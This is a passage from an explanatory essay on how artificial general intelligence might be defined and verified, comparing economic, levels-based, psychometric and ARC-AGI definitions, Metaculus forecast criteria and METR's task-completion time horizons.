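"Most work" is just as open to interpretation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI beats people at 60 of 100 kinds of task, but that those 60 take up only 30% of working hours. It does most work if one counts tasks, but not if one counts hours. Even wordings that sound equivalent can produce very different answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys of experts whose median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Since jobs are made up of tasks, much of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

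Cost is hard to pin down because the price of human work depends on what is counted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures for a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The foundation paid members of the public about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for some 1,470 human attempts. But most of the human fee buys a person's time and willingness to turn up. If one counts only the energy the player's brain uses, priced as electricity, a game costs less than a tenth of a cent. Either figure could be used as the human price, and they differ by a factor of about 19,000.

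People also tend to leave out how often the AI must succeed. A system that gets each step of a job right 95% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if the steps are independent. It might beat a clerk on single steps but do worse on whole jobs, because the clerk notices mistakes and fixes them. Morris and colleagues cite reliability in arguing against the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They think a model that can do mathematics but is not reliably correct has breadth but not enough performance.

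Finally, "AI" may mean one model or all of a company's systems. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. Anyone who credits Astra with the whole proof is combining the abilities of two systems. OpenAI's charter arguably permits this, since it defines AGI as "systems", plural.

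### Economic output

The OpenAI charter's standard of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" dates from 2018 and was still on the company's website in August 2026. The standard is attractive because people care about work and governments already keep statistics on it. The blog Tech Trenches says one could check this definition "because it pointed at payroll".

Testing an AI against the charter's definition requires a list of the economy's tasks, a weight for each, a worker to compare the AI with, and a standard for the finished product. The charter contains none of these, and Astra's published results don't supply them. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the AI works by typing commands. Neither score measures a share of the economy's paid work. The first doesn't mean that Astra can do 73%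 of office work, because OSWorld 2.0 doesn't include each kind of office work in proportion to how much of it people do.

A definition of AGI should also specify whether it counts work that AI *could* do or work that it actually does. The law may stop an AI from prescribing drugs even if it could do so well, so a count of actual work would reflect legal limits as well as ability. Morris and colleagues therefore want definitions to count potential. Some forecasters also use a definition based on potential, an AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not employers adopt it. Fixing the year is sensible because new jobs would otherwise keep changing the list. The drawback of counting potential is that it is hard to prove that AI could do a job nobody has let it try.

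Money is easier to count than work, so some definitions of AGI use it instead. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months. OpenAI and Microsoft put a definition of AGI into a contract, whose history Willison (2026) traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a more definite threshold than the charter provided. According to press reports, their 2023 agreement set it at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made the remaining payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress",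 which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

If AGI is defined as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit, an accountant can check the profit, though the ability to generate it is harder to check. But profit has little to do with general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which earns billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, if several companies built AGI at about the same time and undercut each other's prices, none of them might ever make $100 billion from it.

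### Breadth and depth of performance

DeepMind's Levels keep two questions apart: how well a system performs, and over how wide a range of tasks. A chess program can be superhuman and narrow. For general systems, each level sets a minimum that the system must reach on most cognitive tasks:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
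- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. The chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at mathematics or getting facts right. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) still rates systems of about 2024 as Emerging by this scheme.

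The phrase "outperform humans" in OpenAI's charter is ambiguous. Morris and colleagues match the charter's standard to the Exceptional level, which requires AI to outperform 99% of skilled workers. But the phrase could just as well mean outperforming a typical worker, which is roughly the Competent level. They think Competent AGI fits most older ideas of the term. If an AI met the lower standard but not the higher one, people could argue for years about whether OpenAI had met its own definition.

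With a scale, unlike a single threshold, people can agree that a system has advanced without agreeing that it has reached AGI. Altman seemed to want something similar in 2024, when he told an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that the two of them would probably not agree even on the year it was reached (quoted in Scientific American). "Levels of AGI" also leaves consciousness and physical skill out of its scale, which removes two long-running disputes.

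The Levels don't include a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues say that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard benchmark, so for now anyone who rates Astra has to use judgement. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which must put it well above the Competent level in mathematics. Whether it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, depends on which tasks are on the list. The word "most" is also a problem, because a system could qualify as Competent AGI while doing worse than an unskilled person at a large minority of tasks. If memory were among them, few people would want to call the system general. A related criticism is that the Levels treat generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced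 the two categories, narrow and general, with five degrees based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with people across ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give an AI a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and plot where the AI falls among the people. A score below the human median in any faculty would indicate a serious weakness. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of tasks covers everything people can do. Most of this remains a plan, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests, particularly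 for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### A psychometric profile

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores correlate. They take ten broad abilities from it, adapt tests for each, and make each ability worth 10% of a total score, where 100% means AGI.

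| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

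The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. Its training had ended, so it began every session without any memory of earlier ones. Users can work around this by pasting in long documents each time, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion" because a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another.

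The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points available outside memory storage, or about 63%. If memory storage is given half the weight, the total falls to about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and they warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because strong abilities can offset a total failure elsewhere. One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57%. That seems too harsh for a model with so many uses, but using the geometric mean is as much a choice as using the average.

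Hendrycks and colleagues also explain that by "well-educated adult" they mean more than someone with a college degree. Full marks require mastery of everything tested, from calculus to musical judgement, so many graduates would presumably score below 100%.

Grading is a weaker point, because the paper describes tasks and gives examples but doesn't provide a fixed exam with an answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems themselves, and accept that different people may give different scores. As with the bar exam, a test may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Psychologists find it useful to ask people to repeat a long string of digits backwards because those who can do it tend to do well on other mental tests. A few lines of ordinary code can do it perfectly, but we can't infer from this what else the code can do.

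Astra has no published score on this scale. In August 2026 the project's website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 co-authors, made a forecast in October 2025 that depends on scores for newer models. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports his estimate of a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast has a threshold and dates, but it can be checked only if someone keeps grading new models.

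### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because a system can perform well at a task through extensive practice alone. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills at tasks it wasn't prepared for. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few examples of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore even to discover the goal.

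ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that, for ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it. Some ordinary people can therefore solve each puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 people and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline excludes players who didn't finish the level.

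Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes each stage of the game to the model and sends back its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own model. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

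| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are each the best result in their column, so they differ in effort as well as in harness. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but hardly changes it with the Provider Adapter. Astra can probably work out the games with either harness, but with the Standard one it keeps losing its earlier reasoning and has to reconstruct it from notes. The Standard runs also cost more at every setting, which fits this explanation.

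Either of Astra's scores can be defended. The Provider Adapter is closer in one respect to the conditions that people played under, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. But the Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It is therefore sensible to name the harness whenever one gives the score. OpenAI's launch post gave 99.9% and called the benchmark saturated, which is true for Astra with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness.

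Even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and ARC Prize said so when it launched the test. In these games, the same move always has the same effect and each level has a definite goal, which isn't true of much of life. The series is meant to find things that ordinary people can learn and AI can't. Failing shows that an AI has such a gap, but passing shows only that this test didn't find one.

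The tests also become outdated quickly. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Its *Results* put Astra at 95% on the same benchmark in September 2026, and by 20 November Astra's successor GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. If designers replace each test once AI passes it, the series can show that a system is not yet AGI but can never show that it is. The series would naturally end if nobody could devise another test that ordinary people pass and AI fails, but someone would still have to judge how long the designers should keep trying.

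### Scoring the definitions themselves

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in Mexico, has proposed a framework called DAF-AGI for comparing how well definitions of AGI would serve for public verdicts, such as deciding whether a law or a contract now applies. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five points: whether it comes with a procedure that others could repeat, requires breadth, states what part autonomy plays, specifies whom or what to compare the AI with, and keeps a stable meaning over time. He keeps the ratings separate because a single number would hide the disagreements he wants people to see.

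| Definition | Procedure | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Beats humans at most cognitive tasks" | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| DeepMind's Levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Psychometric profile | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Learning efficiency (ARC-AGI) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

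Aguilera Briones wrote the definition in the first row himself, as a composite of how people commonly talk about AGI. It does badly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the humans for comparison after seeing what the machine is good at.

A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. OpenAI, for example, wrote the definition in its charter and has financial reasons to want AGI declared sooner in some circumstances and later in others. Aguilera Briones says that these incentives do not make the definition false, but they are a reason to have someone else apply it.

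He then tested the definitions on a typical recent claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the loose definition in the first row could support it, and only with a favourable choice of tasks. The charter's definition could not settle the claim without evidence about replacing workers. Current systems rated "Emerging" on DeepMind's Levels. The psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions did not support the claim. The result depends heavily on what the comparison with a "well-educated adult" involves. The claim requires beating such a person at many separate tasks, whereas the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires matching the person across all ten abilities, including memory.

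These verdicts apply to systems from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, and some of the evidence is out of date. For learning efficiency, Aguilera Briones relied on the winning entry's 24% in the 2025 competition. That was already an odd choice, because the entry spent only $0.20 per puzzle and so gave little idea of what the most capable models could do. Astra has since scored 95%. Anyone reaching the same verdict today would have to rely on Astra's score with the Standard harness, or on ARC Prize's statement that no score on its test is enough.

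A more basic limitation of the ratings is that Aguilera Briones designed the framework, chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring. He acknowledges this and calls the result a plausibility argument, since no independent raters have checked his ratings. They might dispute at least one. He rates the psychometric definition "high" for having a repeatable procedure, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to produce different scores, so "partial" seems more accurate. Whether or not one accepts the ratings, the framework is still a useful set of questions to ask about any definition.

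### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers conclude that the field would do better without AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, collect definitions that range from intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are "comparable to (or beyond)" a human's to AI that outperforms the smartest people at every human cognitive skill. Two laboratories could both say they are building AGI while working towards goals that would be reached decades apart.

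A deeper argument is that no amount of evidence will settle the matter. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested" because people go on disputing them even when they know all the facts, since applying the word partly expresses approval. Aguilera Briones thinks AGI resembles these concepts. Calling a machine intelligent praises it as well as describing it, and people differ over which abilities deserve the praise. He points to the dispute in 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Both sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. AGI doesn't fit Gallie's theory perfectly, since he thought the rivals in such disputes recognise a common example, and the nearest thing AGI has to one is the human mind, which is not artificial.

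If this is right, the search for the correct definition of AGI will fail, but a testable claim doesn't need one. In many countries, people legally become adults at 18. Legislators chose that age, and courts can use it to decide who may sign a contract even while philosophers argue about maturity. One can stipulate a meaning for AGI in the same way, as Carnap's explication allows, and defend the choice by explaining what the definition is for.

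Stipulating a definition has its own weakness, because other people still use "AGI" in its everyday senses. A company might announce that it has achieved AGI, put a narrow definition in a footnote, and rely on headlines that leave the definition out. As a precaution, a speaker who has given a complete definition can replace the word "AGI" with it. The word was only an abbreviation if the claim still expresses what the speaker meant. But if the claim now sounds disappointing, readers were inferring something from the word that the definition did not include.

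### Which definition suits which purpose

Aguilera Briones lists four possible uses for a definition: settling public verdicts, giving people a common vocabulary, supporting forecasts and triggering precautions. These uses have different requirements. A definition can be fairly vague if it serves as common vocabulary, but not if it's used in a contract. A definition that triggers precautions should do so early, even if that causes some false alarms. False alarms would be a serious defect in a definition used to decide who owes money to whom.

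A government planning for job losses should use an economic definition, with a fixed list of occupations and separate figures for what AI could do and what employers use it for. It doesn't need to know whether the AI reasons as people do. DeepMind's Levels suit anyone who wants to describe gradual progress to the public, provided they publish the list of tasks they used. Researchers who want to know what a model still lacks will learn most from a psychometric profile, reported as ten scores without the total. The ARC-AGI tests are best for checking whether a model can handle unfamiliar problems, though a failure on them is more conclusive than a success.

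For a contract or a law, the choice of definition matters less than having a published test and a certifier who gains nothing from the result. OpenAI and Microsoft had a largely checkable test, and later a panel of experts, but still removed the condition. A forecaster needs a measure that will keep being published until the forecast comes due, which at present favours the ARC-AGI results over the psychometric score.

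People who worry about catastrophe would often do better to name the specific danger than to refer to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several such names, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen, and "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without human help. They note that such systems might arrive before or after AGI. A safety rule that took effect only at AGI would not cover a system that was excellent at virology but very poor at remembering earlier conversations.

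Burnell and colleagues advise anyone deciding whether to use an AI system for a particular job to test it on the actual work. A company considering Astra to process its invoices can do that without any of the four definitions.

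## Writing criteria that an outsider can check

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether anything has met it. A play-money prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, was to pay out on "yes" if weak AGI had arrived by then and "industry experts" agreed that it had. One trader wanted to bet but rejected that rule because they considered industry experts biased. The rule also didn't specify how many experts had to agree or who counted as one.

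### The parts of a forecast question

A forecast question comes with criteria, the written conditions for answering it yes or no. Forecasters call the act of declaring it decided, and which way, its resolution. A complete question has seven parts:

- Event: what has to happen, and with which AI system
- Threshold: how much of it is enough
- Conditions of testing: the software, help, money and number of attempts that the system may have
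- Source: where the result will appear
- Deadline: the last day that counts
- Judge: who declares the result
- Unclear cases: what happens if a test turns out to be faulty, the source disappears or nobody runs the test

Authors usually state the event but often forget the test conditions. "Astra scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3" was true in September 2026 with OpenAI's harness and false with the standard one. Astra's result with the standard harness cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize, so a question with a $10,000 spending limit might have had a different answer. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five metrics changed after the launch, so a careful author states whether the first or the latest published figure counts.

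The number of attempts matters because people tend to publish their successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine passes a Turing test if it fools at least two of three judges, and that each judge independently identifies it as a machine 70% of the time. It will pass about 22% of the tests. A company that runs the test ten times and announces only its best result has a 91% chance of announcing a pass.

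Decision analysts check a question with the *clairvoyance test*. A question passes if someone who knows every future fact could answer it without any explanation from its author. "Will AI outperform most people by 2028?" fails because she would have to ask which people and at what. "Will ARC Prize's website show a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness at noon GMT on 31 December 2027?" passes because she would only have to look at the page.

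The clairvoyance test catches ambiguity but not irrelevance. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that it was AGI. The clairvoyant could answer easily, and the question resolved "no". But the question was about what a company would say, so the answer didn't show what GPT-5 could do. A question that one person settles by gut feeling can also pass, because the clairvoyant, unlike an outsider, knows how that person will feel.

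### Metaculus's two AGI questions

The best-known forecast questions about AGI are a "weak" and a "strong" one on Metaculus. Both ask when a certain kind of AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". For the weak question, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, chose four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. A single system has to:

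- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that offered the medal for passing as human in typed conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to (if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big, what is too big?);
- match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions test, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
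- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This rule excludes four specialised programs behind one menu, but not one large model trained heavily on exactly these four tests.

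Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posted the strong question seven months later. Its tests only have to be possible for some humans. A play-money copy of it, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the criteria in full. Again a single unified system has to:

- reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
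- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, when given a suitable robot body and written instructions;
- answer at least 90% of questions correctly, on average, across the many subjects of a test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer to each.

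The strong question can resolve in any of three ways. Someone may demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, its developers may make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts may decide by majority vote. A developer's statement is the weakest of these, because it allows a company with an interest in the answer to settle the question without showing anyone the robot. (Huang's "AGI has arrived" would not be enough, since he develops chips rather than Astra and didn't mention the criteria.)

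The wording is also unclear because the system must pass the Turing test "reliably", yet a single demonstration is sufficient. A trader in a related market, *AGI When?*, wondered what percentage "reliably" meant and whether the judges would want more data than two votes out of three. The criteria also changed while the question was open. By February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, they no longer required at least 75% in every subject. A system that averages 93% but gets only 70% in law would fail under the old wording but pass under the new. Manifold promises to use the same criteria as Metaculus but still lists the old ones, so its traders could reasonably disagree about which criteria they bet on.

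Both questions require a system to pass every test, so the outcome depends heavily on whichever test is hardest to pass or to arrange. If a system had an independent 80% chance of passing each of four tests by some date, its chance of passing all four would be 41%. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a more lenient standard based on ten very different tasks. According to the AGI Society, they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

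### Why the weak question's date kept slipping

Metaculus publishes a community median for each question, the date by which forecasters collectively see a 50% chance of resolution. The median for weak AGI at one point reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020, according to The Decoder. It then began to move later, even though AI models were improving quickly.

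| Date of forecast | Median, weak question | Median, strong question |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | |
| 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

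Both questions were still open when forecasters gave the latest of these figures. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weak AGI moved about eighteen months later, so it stayed about two years away.

The median date of a forecast can move later just because time passes without the question resolving. Around the end of 2024, forecasters on Metaculus saw a 25% chance that the weak question would resolve by 10 September 2025, a 50% chance by 11 December 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 October 2029. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 40% of it fell before June 2026. The question hadn't resolved by then, and half of the remaining 60% fell before about March 2029. A forecaster who had learned only that the question was still open should therefore have moved their median to about March 2029. The Metaculus median in June 2026 was nine months earlier.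 Forecasters had apparently become more optimistic about the coming years, but not by enough to make up for the time that had passed, so the median was still later than December 2026.

It is still unclear why the question stayed open while AI did so well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress.

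One possible reason is the *proxy gap*, the difference between what the criteria measure and what people wanted to know. All four tests in the weak question are short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to do a week of office work. Conversely, a system that could do most office work might fail the Turing test because its makers had trained it to admit that it is an AI. A judge could also identify it by its polite refusal to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Bettors in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet the strong question's criteria wouldn't seem to the market's creator to be AGI.

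The proxy gap would explain the delay if models had improved at other things but remained poor at the four tests. That is hard to believe for mathematics, because Astra can solve research-level problems, which are far harder than getting a good SAT score. The explanation fits the Turing test better. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. In an experiment that a trader cites in *AGI When?*, participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act human. But those conversations lasted about five minutes, and Metaculus's administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges to ask adversarial questions. Companies also gain little from a chatbot that can pretend to be a person for longer.

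Several of the tests are obsolete. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, and nobody ever won the silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data made sense in 2020, when researchers still assembled fairly small collections of text. Today's models learn from a large part of the internet, which contains far more than ten SATs, so quite possibly no leading model meets this condition. Outsiders can't check, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

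No one has much reason to run the tests either, because a company gains more publicity from a new mathematical proof than from success at a 1984 video game. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it learns unfamiliar games efficiently, and it might well manage Montezuma's Revenge. But the question's title requires someone to have *tested* the system, so the forecast is partly about whether anyone will do so.

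The strong question is a rough check on these explanations. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the weak question's median moved eight to ten months later, while the strong question's moved four to eight months earlier. If forecasters had lost faith in AI progress, both should have moved later. The strong question is harder, but it doesn't depend on a defunct prize or on secret training data, and a developer's statement can resolve it. This fits the view that obsolete tests and a lack of testers delayed the weak question. The check is rough because the medians are noisy. In the seventeen days between the two October forecasts, the weak median moved two months later and the strong one four months earlier.

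The obsolete tests can't be the full explanation, however. The weak median came nine months closer again after June 2026, so forecasters evidently expect the question to resolve, perhaps because Metaculus will accept a substitute for the Loebner test. Giving a current model all four tests would show what is delaying it. If the model passed them all at the first attempt, the question had stayed open only because nobody had run them; otherwise, we would learn which tests it fails.

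### A measure without the label

People can also forecast AI progress without using the word AGI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. This is called the system's *time horizon*, and people can forecast it without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

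METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (Where it lacks reliable times, it relies on estimates.) The AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, *p*, to the task's length in human time, *t*. One can write the curve as

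ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*H* / *t*)

where *β* is the steepness of the curve and *H* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. For an 80% chance of success the left-hand side has to be ln 4, or about 1.39, so the task must be shorter than *H* by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.39/*β*.

That factor can be large. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article about the AGI debate, quotes a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and only 70 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.41, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives an extrapolated horizon of about 19 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the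 50% figure is a poor guide for anyone who plans to leave an AI unsupervised.

Huxiu describes the figures as how long the model can work independently, which is a common misreading. A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The horizon also does not mean that the AI has an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

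As the subject of a forecast question, the time horizon has clear advantages over weak AGI. METR regularly runs the test, publishes the results and explains its method. Still, "the best AI will have a time horizon of 24 hours" is not a complete question. It doesn't specify the success rate, the set of tasks or how to treat statistical error, and each of these can change the answer:

- In January 2026 METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% as a result, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves hadn't changed (METR (2026) reports these revisions).
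- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had done nearly all the tasks, so the few long ones left could hardly distinguish a very good model from an even better one.
- METR doesn't test every model. Its published list omitted GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others, so "the best AI" can only mean the best that METR has tested.

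METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), redid the calculation without that assumption. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A question about the doubling time is therefore safer than one about a horizon of a particular number of hours.

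Equal steps on METR's scale are not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. So raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The time horizon also has a proxy gap. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained technical problems with answers that a computer can check, and METR found that AI does worse on messier ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that companies can buy training data for these kinds of task. When the essay was written, the range of lengths that mattered most contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. The essay argues that the chart may be a poor guide to other skills because companies work on the skills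 it measures for commercial reasons. It doesn't accuse them of targeting the chart.

METR had warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its old tasks, and in November 2026 it published results from a new set with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks help, but they are expensive, because establishing that a task takes 27 hours requires paying a professional for more than three working days.

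Much valuable work has no answer a computer can check, so METR included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Irving thinks the arrival of superintelligence depends on fuzzy tasks like these. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, but METR could repeat them with each new model.

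A complete question about the time horizon might be: "By 31 December 2027, will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours for any public model, using the tasks with checkable answers from its November 2026 report?" If METR publishes no new horizons for those tasks, the question is void. At the reported rate of doubling, models would pass 100 hours after about seven months, so someone who answers "no" expects either that progress will slow or that METR's tasks will be too short to measure a horizon that long.

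### "AGI has arrived" as a complete question

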